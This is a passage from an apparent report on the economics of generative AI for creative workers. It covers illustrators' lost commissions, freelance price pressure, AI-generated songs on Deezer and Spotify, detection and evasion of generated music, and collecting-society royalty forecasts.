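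The reported 65% fall in the number of commissioned images that members licensed has a similar problem, because part of it seems to come from fewer people answering the question. The total fell from about 1.8 million in 2025 to 628,000 in 2026, while the average per person fell 54%, from 10,500 to 4,800. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 171 people answered in 2025 and 131 in 2026. A 54% fall per person would still be severe, but it could have causes besides AI, and one photographer with a very large collection could shift the average.

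The Society of Authors' figures are old. The Bookseller puts the number of replies at 787, at most about 6% of those invited, and only some came from illustrators. According to Publishers Weekly, a joint report by five British creators' bodies in January 2026 put the share of illustrators who had commissions cancelled or redirected at 26%, and the share with lower earnings at 37%. Both percentages match the early 2024 figures in CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse* (2025), so they describe the effects of generators much weaker than today's.

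How a survey recruits artists can greatly affect its results. Jiang and colleagues found 343 of their 378 artists through social media and checked portfolios or other evidence to make sure they were professionals. Of these respondents, 99% disliked generative AI. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,033 creatives surveyed by Shutterstock's subsidiary Envato used AI every day. Critics of AI had good reason to answer Jiang and colleagues' survey, and Envato benefits if using AI looks normal, so neither result can be taken to represent artists in general.

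### Why faster work can lower prices

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. The researcher, a former platform freelancer, found them through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. Each had completed at least three paid projects and earned more than $300. Eleven worked in design and media, and most of the rest in software, marketing or writing.

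Twenty-one of the 30 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. In design and media, 10 of the 11 used it and seven said it was replacing work. Most of those who said it was replacing work expected it to affect others, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks, or freelancers in other fields.

One former graphic designer described an informal rule in a community of freelancers against designing a logo for less than $5. Prices had since dropped to between $1 and $3. The designer first blamed inexperienced newcomers who undercut others, then template services such as Canva, and AI. In another interview, a marketing freelancer said that clients explained their lower offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." The freelancer may have to accept the lower price even if the client has never tried to do the work with AI.

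The paper calls the resulting problem an "adoption bind". Suppose a designer charges $50 for a logo that takes ten hours, or $5 an hour. A generator cuts the time to two hours, so the designer earns $25 an hour as long as the price holds. If competitors save the same time and bid the price down to $10, the designer is back to $5 an hour and needs five times as many clients to fill the week. A designer who refuses to use the generator still spends ten hours on each logo and now earns $1 an hour.

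The interviews support parts of this explanation but don't test it. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most were young students, who may do more basic work than established designers. The researcher classified the answers, and no second person checked them independently. The paper suggests tracking what clients offer for the same task over time to see whether prices fall as the work gets faster.

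### Correcting generated images and losing skills

Fixing generated images has replaced some of the work that clients used to give illustrators. Comics artists in the Association of Illustrators' survey had lost jobs to AI, but clients had also hired them to redraw or refine generated art, according to Corrêa de Brito. The survey found that 36% of illustrators had received such requests, though this probably includes people who refused them. The published results don't give the fees.

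In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that correcting AI-generated work pays freelancers less and gradually makes them less skilled. Freelancers learn mostly through paid projects because they have no employer to train them. If clients produce the first version with AI and pay only for corrections, freelancers spend their time fixing errors and get less practice making work from scratch. Clients also tend to see correction as work almost anyone could do, which lowers the fee further.

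Rajpal's main precedent is translation. Long before ChatGPT, translation companies began giving translators machine drafts to correct and paying them less than for a new translation. But a mistranslation is hard to spot in a fluent sentence, so correcting a draft can take more care than translating the original. Rajpal sees the same change in software, where programmers increasingly review AI-written code.

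This position paper doesn't measure anyone's skills. It draws on other research and an unfinished interview study, and neither of its two main cases involves pictures. The argument may apply to illustrators only in part. Someone who redraws a whole generated picture still practises drawing, anatomy and colour, but gets less practice at inventing a composition. Someone who only fixes hands and lettering loses much more practice.

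Rajpal also expects the correction work to disappear as AI improves. Illustrators may lose this work soon, since newer image generators can already make small changes on request. If they do, the drop in correction requests would mean that clients no longer need the help, not that they have gone back to commissioning original pictures.

### Junior jobs and outside designers

Beginners often learn from the simplest design tasks. A web developer interviewed for the Bangladeshi study said junior positions had vanished and that one senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people. This is one person's impression, but it fits the reduced hiring of young workers at US companies that adopted AI. If studios stop paying juniors to make banners and simple logos, they may later struggle to find experienced designers.

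In an early case from advertising, the large Chinese marketing company BlueFocus told its staff in April 2023 that it would stop hiring outside designers and copywriters and use generative AI instead. Freelancers and small studios were easier to cut than employees, because the company only had to stop sending them work. The announcement shows what managers intended, but not how many designers lost work or whether the company later needed some of them again.

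CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, published an account of a French photographer who lost a €15,000 job to an agency offering an entirely AI-generated campaign. Azmi (2026) reports in *Hired to draw, told to prompt* that AI is gradually replacing illustrators' traditional work in Malaysia.

Some employers may be cutting too much. According to Foley's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (2026), D&AD, a British organisation for design and advertising, found that the industry was cutting things AI could not replace. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, describing "redistribution rather than replacement". Adobe surveyed 1,433 creatives and compared US job advertisements from two periods six months apart. Advertisements for creative professionals rose, and more of them explicitly listed AI skills. However, Adobe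 sells AI tools to these workers, and six months is too short to rule out a seasonal change. Total advertisements for creative professionals could also rise while openings for beginners fell.

### Time saved, new services and cheaper pictures

Many creatives save time with AI. A Bangladeshi freelancer who works in digital marketing and design used two AI systems every day and said work now took much less time. But only one in four creatives in Envato's survey reported any financial gain. Some of the others may have gained free time or an easier job, and some may have charged clients less.

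Small businesses have gained more clearly. In *Slop or savour* (Lok, 2026), restaurant owners in Singapore said that generated food pictures let them launch marketing in days instead of weeks and cost far less than a photo shoot. The pictures expand the market when a café could never have afforded a photographer, but when they replace shoots a café used to pay for, the savings come at the photographer's expense. Many customers dislike the pictures because they worry that the food won't match, so owners may lose some of what they save.

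Restaurants' dissatisfaction with raw generated pictures has also created work. Some agencies now make these pictures look more realistic and adapt them to a client's brand. Agencies that specialise in AI content said demand had risen sharply in six months, in CNA's *As generative AI ads flood Singapore market* (2026). These agencies benefit from reporting high demand, and the people they hire may not be the photographers who used to do the shoots.

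One illustrator and printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of generated art had brought in more customers, because people cared about handmade things more than expected. Another artist was getting by on a single freelance contract, for work so specialised that the client would have trouble finding a replacement.

### Client rules and union contracts

About a third of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey said that clients or superiors encouraged them to use AI, a third said they were discouraged from using it, and a third reported neither, or mixed messages. Encouragement came mostly from employers, who expected staff to work faster. One artist's former boss said that employees who wanted a future at the company had to embrace AI. Freelancers were more likely to have clients who discouraged the use of AI.

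These clients worried about copyright, poor quality and their reputation, and some also wanted to protect confidential material. One illustrator said that publishing clients strictly enforced rules against AI, while advertising clients were less strict. Many conventions ban AI-generated work from the areas where artists sell their own. Such rules protect some demand for human-made pictures, but artists can still be falsely accused of using AI. One artist now spends unpaid time recording how most pieces are made, as proof.

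Rules on AI use depend heavily on trust. More than half of the creatives in Envato's survey didn't tell clients that they used AI, according to May. Not all of them were breaking an agreement, since many contracts don't mention AI and some clients don't care. But a client who pays extra for human-made work may not be getting it, and an illustrator who follows the rules may be competing on price with someone who breaks them.

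Most visual artists have no union to negotiate these terms. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents worked in an industry with organised labour but only 12% were union members, and 57% said AI had reduced their bargaining power. US competition law generally stops independent contractors from setting fees together, so a union contract does little for a freelance illustrator who finds clients one at a time.

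Animation is one of the few visual fields with a strong union. The Animation Guild, which represents artists at Hollywood studios, ratified a contract in December 2024 that requires studios to notify and consult artists about generative AI but doesn't ban its use. Some members campaigned against the contract because they thought its protections were too weak.

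## Generated songs on streaming services

Streaming services pay everyone from a shared royalty pool, so musicians can lose income when people or bots play generated songs, even if listeners pay as much as before and play the same human-made songs as often. By June 2026, generated songs made up about half of new uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service. On Spotify, the largest service, they earned only about 0.3% of royalties in the first five months of that year.

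### Dividing the royalty pool

Suppose a service has $1,000,000 to pay out for a month in which listeners stream songs 250 million times. Each stream earns $0.004. If 2% of those streams go to generated songs and subscribers pay the same fee as before, the generated songs earn $20,000 and human artists share the other $980,000.

Now suppose that listeners still play human-made songs 250 million times and the 5 million generated streams are extra. Unless these bring in new subscribers or advertising, the pool stays at $1,000,000, the rate per stream drops to about $0.00392, and human artists lose $19,608 in total. That is almost as much as they lose when generated songs replace human-made ones. But here every artist earns about 2% less per stream, whereas with replacement only the artists whose songs people stopped playing lose money.

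Market expansion is therefore worse for musicians than for stock photographers, who lose nothing when a library makes an extra sale of a generated picture.

Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) calls this way of dividing the money the pro rata model and says that Spotify, Apple Music and several other companies use it. The model also makes fraud profitable. A bot playing two-minute songs day and night on a $10-a-month account would generate 21,600 streams in 30 days. At the rate above, those streams would earn about $86, mostly from other subscribers' fees. If the service instead divided each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played, the account could earn back at most its own $10.

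This weakness is older than music generators. The musician dadadrummer writes in *a modest proposal* that artists who don't game the system have long lost income to those who do. dadadrummer also objects to Spotify's rule that tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year earn nothing, and says it excludes 88% of the tracks on the service. The rule keeps rarely played generated songs from earning money, but it does the same to little-known human artists.

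### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Deezer has counted fully generated songs since January 2025. The table combines figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) with earlier ones from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) and We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

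| Month | Generated tracks per day | Share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | about 90,000 |

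Generated uploads to Deezer grew ninefold in 17 months, while other uploads stayed at roughly 80,000 to 100,000 a day. These counts show no sign that generated songs are displacing other uploads, although some of those other uploads may be generated songs that Deezer failed to detect.

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an October 2026 announcement from Deezer, again gave a figure of nearly 90,000 generated songs a day and a total of more than 42 million detected by the end of August. Deezer detected 13.4 million in 2025, and 90,000 a day for the first eight months of 2026 would add only about 22 million. The rest may be older songs that Deezer found later in its catalogue.

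Generated songs make up a far smaller share of listening. In November 2025, they accounted for about 0.5% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those fraudulent. Since January 2026, Deezer has put their share at 1% to 3% of streams, and it says up to 85% of streams of generated songs were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% of that 1% to 3% were fraudulent, genuine plays of generated songs made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

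Deezer removes fraudulent streams before it divides the royalty pool. In the earlier example, removing 85% of the 5 million generated streams would leave 750,000 and reduce human artists' loss from about $20,000 to about $3,000. Deezer calls the effect on artists' royalties minimal. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it if the detection works.

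### How detection works and how uploaders can evade it

Deezer's software breaks a song's sound into frequencies and searches for small peaks that generators leave behind. These peaks rarely occur in real recordings, and people usually can't hear them. Each generator leaves its own pattern, so the software can also identify which one made the song.

Deezer says it misses about two in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. If it received 90,000 of each a day, it would miss about 180 generated tracks and wrongly flag up to nine human-made ones a day, or roughly 3,300 a year. Each wrong flag could keep a real musician out of recommendations.

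*An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti et al., 2026) reports that an open-source version of the method correctly classified 99.6% of 2,000 songs, half of which were generated. But the method is easy to evade. The researchers made 20 songs with Suno, altered each one slightly and uploaded them to Deezer, which flagged none of them. The alterations were MP3 compression, a pitch change, added reverb and reconstruction by another AI model. Listeners could notice only the pitch change. Training the open-source version on altered songs restored its accuracy to 95%, although uploaders could look for new alterations. Deezer told the researchers it was working on the problem.

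Deezer's figures therefore cover mainly songs whose makers did not try to hide that the songs were generated. People committing fraud have the most reason to hide this, so the number of generated songs and their share of streams could be higher than Deezer reports.

### Fake plays and impersonation

Most streaming fraud on Deezer seems to involve songs that the company has not identified as generated. Deezer judged 8% of all streams in 2025 fraudulent. If generated songs received 1% to 3% of all streams and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, generated songs accounted for about 11% to 32% of the fraud.

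Song generators make streaming fraud easier to hide. A million plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but spread evenly across 1,000 songs they look more like ordinary listening. A subscriber to Suno's Pro plan can make 1,000 songs in two months. The law firm Venable (2026) describes people who combine mass uploads with bots, very short tracks, misleading artist pages and impersonation.

Impersonation can earn money from real listeners, so it is hard to find by looking for bots. According to TIME's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026), scammers have uploaded generated songs to the artist pages of SOPHIE, an electronic music producer who died in 2021, and Uncle Tupelo, a band that broke up in the 1990s. Fans who see a new release there may play it because they trust the name. Something similar happened to the British folk singer Ormella in January 2026, days after Ormella released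 live recordings made without AI.

Record companies ask streaming services to remove generated songs, though some also sign agreements with companies that make music generators. By March 2026, Sony Music had asked services to remove more than 135,000 songs that impersonated its artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

### Background music

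People who play a playlist to study or sleep often don't know who made the songs, so a generated track can replace a human-made one without their noticing. ITC.ua's *AI generated music steals listeners and profits from real artists* summarises reporting by the Pitchfork journalist Kieran Press-Reynolds on lo-fi, a dreamy, unobtrusive style that became popular through YouTube streams. Generated tracks have flooded the genre, and many of its artists have lost royalties and contracts. The article gives no figures for the lost income or the number of artists affected.

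Artists like these can lose far more than the average. Suppose a lo-fi musician gets a million streams a year and earns $4,000. A 2% fall in the rate per stream would cost the musician $80, but losing 30% of those streams because playlists switched to generated tracks would cost $1,200. Even when the average loss across a service is small, musicians in a few genres can lose so much that they can no longer make a living.

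### Generated acts with real audiences

In summer 2025, The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated act that posed as a human band, received millions of streams within weeks. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) puts the act's audience at nearly a million Spotify listeners. The act's creator eventually disclosed the use of AI, although Spotify did not require disclosure.

Playlists helped the act reach listeners. Its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Some of these listeners may have chosen the band, but others may hardly have noticed it, so it is hard to separate a generated act from background music. At $0.004 a stream, each million streams would have earned about $4,000, far more than the few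 cents each song cost to make but a very small share of a service's total payouts.

By the end of November 2025, generated songs had topped music charts, according to DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025). Billboard, which compiles the main US charts, uses Deezer's software to find out which songs on its charts are generated.

### An estimate of royalties lost on Spotify

Wu and colleagues made the most useful estimate of what generated songs take from the royalty pool. They used a published copy of Spotify's catalogue data and their own record of the songs Spotify recommends. Spotify did not label generated songs, so they searched Deezer for tracks released since January 2024 and found labels for 40.7 million of them. They then compared how often people played a fixed set of songs between January and May 2026.

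About 93% of the generated tracks had too few plays for Spotify to report a number, compared with 67.5% of the human-made ones. One in 1,000 generated tracks and one in 100 human-made tracks had at least 100,000 plays. Wu and colleagues multiplied each song's share of plays by Spotify's average monthly payout in 2025, and concluded that generated songs took about 0.3% of royalties, or $13.4 million in five months.

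This estimate agrees well with Deezer's figures, which imply that 0.15% to 0.45% of its streams are genuine plays of generated songs. The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on Deezer's labels. Deezer kept generated songs out of its recommendations, while Wu and colleagues report that Spotify had no plans to do so. This suggests that Deezer's rules are not the only reason for the low share.

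The Spotify estimate could be too high or too low. It counts every play equally, although Spotify pays different rates in different countries, and it may include fake plays that Spotify refused to pay for. But it leaves out newer releases and any generated songs that Deezer didn't detect.

If the loss were shared in proportion to earnings, a musician who would have earned $10,000 a year from Spotify would lose about $30. Because royalties come from a shared pool, the average loss is about the same whether generated songs replaced human-made ones or added to total listening. It would be smaller if generated songs attracted subscribers who would not otherwise have joined, but the study has no data on that.

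Deezer cites a far more pessimistic forecast from a study by CISAC, an international body for organisations that collect creators' royalties, and the consulting firm PMP Strategy. It found that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. The forecast isn't limited to streaming, so it may still turn out to be right, but to reach that level within streaming, the share that generated songs take would have to grow about eightyfold in two years.

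### Telling generated songs from human-made ones

Most listeners can't reliably recognise a generated song. Deezer (2025) and the polling company Ipsos played two generated songs and one human-made song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% failed to tell which was which. If passing required three correct answers, guessing separately for each song would have produced a pass rate of 12.5%, well above the actual 3%. The generated songs may have sounded more human than people expected, or the real one less so. Three songs are too few to generalise from, but in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners who heard random pairs of songs also did no better than chance.

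Many people have AI-generated songs in their collections without knowing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one. However, that figure includes people with only one such song in their whole library, and some songs could have been flagged by mistake. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 human-made tracks, about 10% of people with 1,000 songs would have at least one false alarm. Errors at that rate would not explain most of the 57% unless the libraries were very large.

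Listeners tend to respond less favourably to songs labelled as AI-generated. In experiments described in ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI* (2026), people were more likely to want to hear generated songs again than human-made ones. When they were told that AI was used, they became less willing to listen again or pay, and pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. Music Business Worldwide describes a study by Wu and Holmes in which people engaged less deeply with songs labelled as AI, even if a human had made them. Abel and Johnson's readers, by contrast, paid as much for stories labelled as AI-written as for those labelled as human-written. The difference may be that music listeners care more about who the artist is, but it is also easier to say you would pay less than to actually do so.

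### Labels, recommendations, removal and payment

Deezer has gone furthest in restricting generated songs. In June 2025 it began labelling albums that contain them, and it leaves these songs out of its automatic recommendations and its own playlists. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete generated tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. It also promised to add a setting before the end of 2026 that removes generated songs from a user's search results. Deezer still pays for genuine plays of the generated songs that remain.

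Spotify concentrated first on spam and impersonation. In September 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in 12 months (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*). That description could cover duplicates and other spam as well as generated songs, although Wu and colleagues treat all of the tracks as generated. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Spotify had also kept 50 million tracks out of its recommendations.

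In August 2026, Spotify announced "AI Persona" badges for artist profiles that don't represent a real person. Spotify says the badge is about the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. A real musician who uploads fully generated songs would therefore not get one. Spotify has separate credits for AI use in a song, but it relies on artists to report it. Apple Music instead labels the music itself when AI played a material part in making it, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. It also relies on others to disclose AI use.

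Disclosure is a weak safeguard because most independent musicians upload their work through distributors, companies that pass songs on to the streaming services with very little checking. Wu and colleagues sent eight generated songs to each of 11 distributors. Five distributors prohibited such songs at the time, but four of those five accepted all eight. In total, the distributors approved 73 of the 88 songs, and Spotify accepted all 73. Only two distributors recognised any of the songs as generated, and both allow AI music.

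Wu and colleagues suggest making mass uploads more expensive. Most of the distributors charge a flat annual fee, so the cost per song approaches zero for someone who uploads thousands. A fee that rose with the number of songs would hardly affect a band that releases one album a year. But it would do little against a generated act with a few popular songs or a fraudster who splits uploads across many accounts.

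### Why listening has lagged behind uploads

Uploading a generated song makes financial sense even if almost nobody will play it. Wu and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription to a generator and a distributor costs about $126 and covers 6,000 songs, or about two cents each. Their figures imply a payment of a little under $0.003 a play, so one song with about 45,000 plays would cover the cost of all 6,000. Upload counts therefore reflect how cheap it is to make and upload songs, as they do for generated images on Adobe Stock.

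Listeners' time is limited, and most people spend it on artists they already know. Even human-made songs usually go unheard. Wu and colleagues found that after a human musician's first big hit, the typical number of daily plays for later songs was 16 times that for earlier ones. For generated acts it was five times, so a big hit does less to build a following for them.

Recommendations also limit the audience for generated songs. These songs made up 5.1% of the Spotify catalogue that Wu and colleagues studied but only 1.2% of the songs in its main recommendation network, and recommendations from 84% of the human-made songs there never led to a generated one. Spotify's Sam Duboff gives a simpler reason in eWeek's *Spotify Removes 75M AI Spam Tracks in Major Crackdown*, saying that music which takes little effort "tends to be low quality and doesn't find an audience". His explanation is less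 convincing now that listeners in experiments can't recognise generated songs and sometimes prefer them.

The gap shows some signs of narrowing. In the latest month Wu and colleagues examined, about 8,500 new generated songs reached 6,000 plays a month, compared with an average of 72,000 new human-made songs in late 2025. Generated songs were thus about a tenth of new releases that reached this level, far more than their 0.3% share of royalties. Bots may have inflated some of these numbers. The royalty share is also lower because older songs and the biggest hits, nearly all of them human-made, earn most of the royalties.

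On Deezer, the share of streams going to generated songs rose from 0.5% in November 2025 to between 1% and 3% in January 2026. Daily generated uploads have grown by half since then, but Deezer still gives the same range, which is wide enough that the share could have tripled. But streaming users have become less willing to try a fully generated song out of curiosity, with 61% saying they would in the 2026 Deezer survey, down from 66% a year earlier.

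## Library music and music written to order

Library music is ready-made music that people license for film, television, advertising and online video. It is the part of the music business most like stock photography, because buyers usually want something that fits the scene and don't mind who made it. In CISAC's 2024 forecast, most of the royalties that music creators could lose by 2028 are for background music of this kind. Total royalties have grown since then, but composers of background music could have lost a lot without much effect on the total.

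### How composers earn money

Composers who write music for screens and shops can earn commission fees. They can also earn licence fees, which the music library usually shares with them. They also earn royalties when broadcasters, video services, shops or restaurants play their music. Collecting societies, such as PRS for Music in Britain and GEMA in Germany, charge these businesses and divide the money among their members.

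Games produce few such royalties, so their composers depend mostly on the commission fee. Session musicians usually get a fee for each recording session, and they lose all of it when a client chooses a generated track instead.

Suppose a composer gives a library a track for no fee. A television producer licenses it for $400, and the composer gets half. Broadcasts later earn the composer another $600 in royalties, for a total of $800. Another library offers to buy the same track outright for $500. The composer gets that money at once, whether or not anyone uses the track, but earns nothing more even if it appears in a hundred advertisements.

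The composer with the royalty deal would lose income whenever a producer picked a generated track instead. The composer who sold outright would lose nothing on old tracks, but would earn less from new ones if the library bought fewer or paid less for them.

### Subscriptions and outright purchase before generators

Music libraries began moving away from royalties well before music generators could produce good music. Epidemic Sound, which started in Stockholm in 2009, bought tracks outright and licensed them directly to customers, so they owed nothing to a collecting society. It sold subscriptions to people who make online videos and shared the tracks' streaming income with their composers. Artlist began selling unlimited music for a yearly fee in 2016, so an extra track cost the subscriber nothing, as with microstock subscriptions.

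Meta has offered its own library of free tracks for social media posts since 2017, according to PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024). Social platforms have since passed traditional music libraries as the main source of music for video, according to a survey by the US music college Berklee (2026). That shift takes customers from the libraries whether or not the platforms' music is AI-generated.

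A video maker with a music subscription saves little by switching to a generator such as Suno, whose Pro plan costs $8 a month. A company that used to commission its music or a library that stops buying tracks can save much more.

### The forecast for 2028

For the forecast CISAC commissioned, PMP Strategy's consultants first projected what societies would collect for music creators in 2028 without generated music. They then used interviews and workshops with about 50 people from the industry, including staff of the societies, to estimate how much of each type of income would be lost to generated music. They projected a loss of 24%, or about €4 billion, in 2028, and a total of €10 billion over five years.

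Only about €0.9 billion of the 2028 loss comes from music streaming. Most of the rest comes from background music in videos, television programmes, games and public places. PMP Strategy expected generated music to earn about 60% of music libraries' revenue by 2028, because business customers want to cut costs and the tools could already produce background music that was good enough in 2024. It thought main themes for films and games would be safer, except in low-budget productions.

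The 60% is a share of the market, so human composers could lose less than 60% of their income. If library revenue grew by half and generated music took 60% of the new total, human-made music would earn 40% less than before.

An earlier study by the research company Goldmedia reached a similar result for the German and French societies, GEMA and SACEM. According to GEMA, Goldmedia estimated that 27% of creators' revenue was at risk and that the two societies' members would lose a total of €2.7 billion by 2028. Collecting societies paid for both forecasts and have used them to argue for stronger protection. In *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), for example, CISAC calls on policymakers to safeguard creators' rights.

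### How the result depends on the assumptions

Collecting societies took in €12.59 billion for music in 2024, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). The table applies PMP Strategy's loss rates for 2028 to that sum. The split by source is calculated from the 2025 figures and growth rates in Schlinger's *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (2026).

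| Source of royalties | Collected in 2024 | Forecast loss rate | Loss at 2024 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | €5.14 billion | 30% | €1.54 billion |
| Television and radio | €3.42 billion | 22% | €0.75 billion |
| Live and background music | €3.59 billion | 22% | €0.79 billion |
| CDs, video and other | €0.44 billion | up to 21% | up to €0.09 billion |
| Total | €12.59 billion | about 25% | about €3.2 billion |

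The total is close to PMP Strategy's 24%, and nearly half of it comes from the 30% rate for digital services. If that rate were 10%, the overall loss would be 17%. The rates are judgments the consultants made after talking to people in the industry, many of whom had reason to fear generated music.

The 22% loss for live and background music is especially hard to accept. This category combines concerts with music in shops and restaurants, but PMP Strategy mentions only shops, malls and restaurants when explaining the loss. If concerts bring in half the money and lose nothing, background music would have to lose 44% for the category to lose 22%.

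PMP Strategy measures its forecast loss of 24% against a 2028 baseline of about €16 billion, which assumes no generated music. Societies collected about €11.7 billion for music in 2023, so reaching the baseline requires growth of about 6.4% a year. Losing 24% of €16 billion leaves €12.2 billion, which is still more than in 2023. The same percentage loss would leave only €10.9 billion if growth were 4% a year, and €13.1 billion if it were 8%. Composers as a group could therefore collect more in 2028 than in 2023 even if the forecast is right, so rising royalties alone can't refute it.

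The forecast also leaves out part of composers' income. For music, PMP Strategy counted only the money that passes through collecting societies. It expected composers to get fewer commissions for films and games, but the €4 billion does not include the fees they would lose.

### What societies have collected since

In 2025, CISAC's members collected a record €15.5 billion across music, film, art, theatre and literature, 11.3% more than in 2024. Schlinger reports that about 52% of the increase came from counting a new member, The Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC), for the first time. The MLC has collected US streaming royalties for songwriters and publishers since 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Songwriters were already getting this money, so adding it to CISAC's total did not increase their income. Without The MLC, collections grew by about 5.4%, down from 6.6% the year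 before.

Most of the large national societies also grew in 2025. PRS for Music collected 7.7% more, according to Creative Industries News. The American society ASCAP grew by 6% and GEMA by 0.4%, according to Music In Africa's *Sacem distributes $1.69bn in 2025 as digital growth surpasses France*. APRA AMCOS's *Year in Review* reports record revenue at the Australian society in the year to June 2026. The research firm MIDiA puts the latest annual growth of music publishers, who share royalties with songwriters, at almost 10% (Schlinger, 2026, *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing*).

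These results allow a rough test of the forecast. On a steady path from €11.7 billion in 2023 to €16 billion in 2028, music collections without AI losses would have been about €13.3 billion in 2025. If annual AI losses grew at a constant rate from 2024, reached €4 billion in 2028 and totalled €10 billion over the period, the 2025 loss would have been about €1.1 billion. Schlinger's shares for each source don't all fit one total, but they imply that societies collected between €14.0 billion and €14.9 billion for music. Subtracting about €0.8 billion for the new member leaves €13.2 billion to €14.1 billion. This is close to or above the path without AI losses, so there is no sign of a €1.1 billion loss, though better licensing deals could have offset a smaller one.

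The forecast has clearly been too pessimistic about streaming so far. PMP Strategy expected generated music to take about 5% of streaming revenue from human-made music in 2025. Wu and colleagues estimated the figure for Spotify at about 0.3% of royalties in early 2026. The forecast for background music could still be right, because a business choosing music for a video doesn't need to find an audience for the music.

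The breakdown by source is less reassuring for composers of background music. Royalties from television and radio, where much of their work plays, fell by about 3% in 2025, while royalties from live and background music rose by 7.7%. Digital royalties rose by 27.9%, or by about 12% without the new member's money, if all of that money was digital.

The fall in broadcasting probably has other causes. Broadcasting royalties had already fallen by 5.3% in 2023 before rising by 1.2% in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*. Advertising pays for much of commercial television, and GEMA's *total income* reports that the German advertising market declined in 2025, particularly on television. A broadcaster whose licence payments depend on its revenue pays less when its advertising sales fall, even if it plays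 the same music.

Results for music in public places are also mixed. In Britain, PPL, which collects for performers and record companies, earned £122.9 million in 2025 from recorded music in shops, bars, gyms and similar places. That was a rise of 1% from 2024, which was below inflation, but PPL pointed to a difficult economy. PRS for Music, which collects for composers, saw its income from pubs, clubs and restaurants rise, according to Music Week's *PRS For Music royalty collections increase 8% to £1.2 billion in 2025*.

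### How a growing total can hide losses

Record-high royalties are the best argument that generators are not yet hurting composers. They are good evidence that generated music has not caused a general collapse, but weak evidence about any particular group of composers. Suppose a collecting society takes in €1,000 million, of which €100 million is for background music. If background music loses 30% and everything else grows by 10%, the society still reports 6% growth, to €1,060 million.

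The blanket licences that many broadcasters buy make losses even harder to see. A blanket licence covers all the music a society represents for one yearly payment. Suppose a channel pays €10 million a year and library music fills 20% of its music time, so library composers get €2 million. The channel then replaces half of its library music with generated tracks that earn no royalties. If it still pays €10 million, library music makes up 10 of every 90 minutes that earn royalties, and library composers' income drops to about €1.1 million. The difference goes to other composers, and the society's total stays the same.

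The total falls only if the channel negotiates a cheaper licence. PMP Strategy's forecast therefore depends on how much generated music businesses use and on whether they pay less when they use less human-made music. Shops may be able to reduce their payments more easily than broadcasters, since a shop that plays only generated music may not need a licence. Because of blanket licences, composers as a group could do better than the forecast suggests while library composers do much worse than average.

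Royalties also arrive late. A collecting society may take many months to pay for a broadcast, and a television series earns its composer royalties each time a channel repeats it, so a composer whose commissions stopped in 2025 could still earn good royalties in 2026.

Australia's music industry revenue grew by 5.2% in 2024–25, but artists' incomes grew by only 0.9%, a fall after inflation, APRA AMCOS told the Australian government. The median artist earned A$14,800 a year. These figures cover all kinds of artists and don't isolate the effect of AI. In Canada, SOCAN's chief executive, Jennifer Brown, has also spoken of a gap between the society's growth and creators' situation, according to That Eric Alper's *SOCAN Hits Record $587M as Canadian Music Creators Navigate a Shifting Digital*.

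To show any losses among library composers, a collecting society would have to publish its payments for background music separately from other royalties. It already has much of the information because broadcasters report which pieces they use. Tracking the same composers from year to year would also show whether each was receiving less because more members were sharing the money.

### Surveys of composers and video makers

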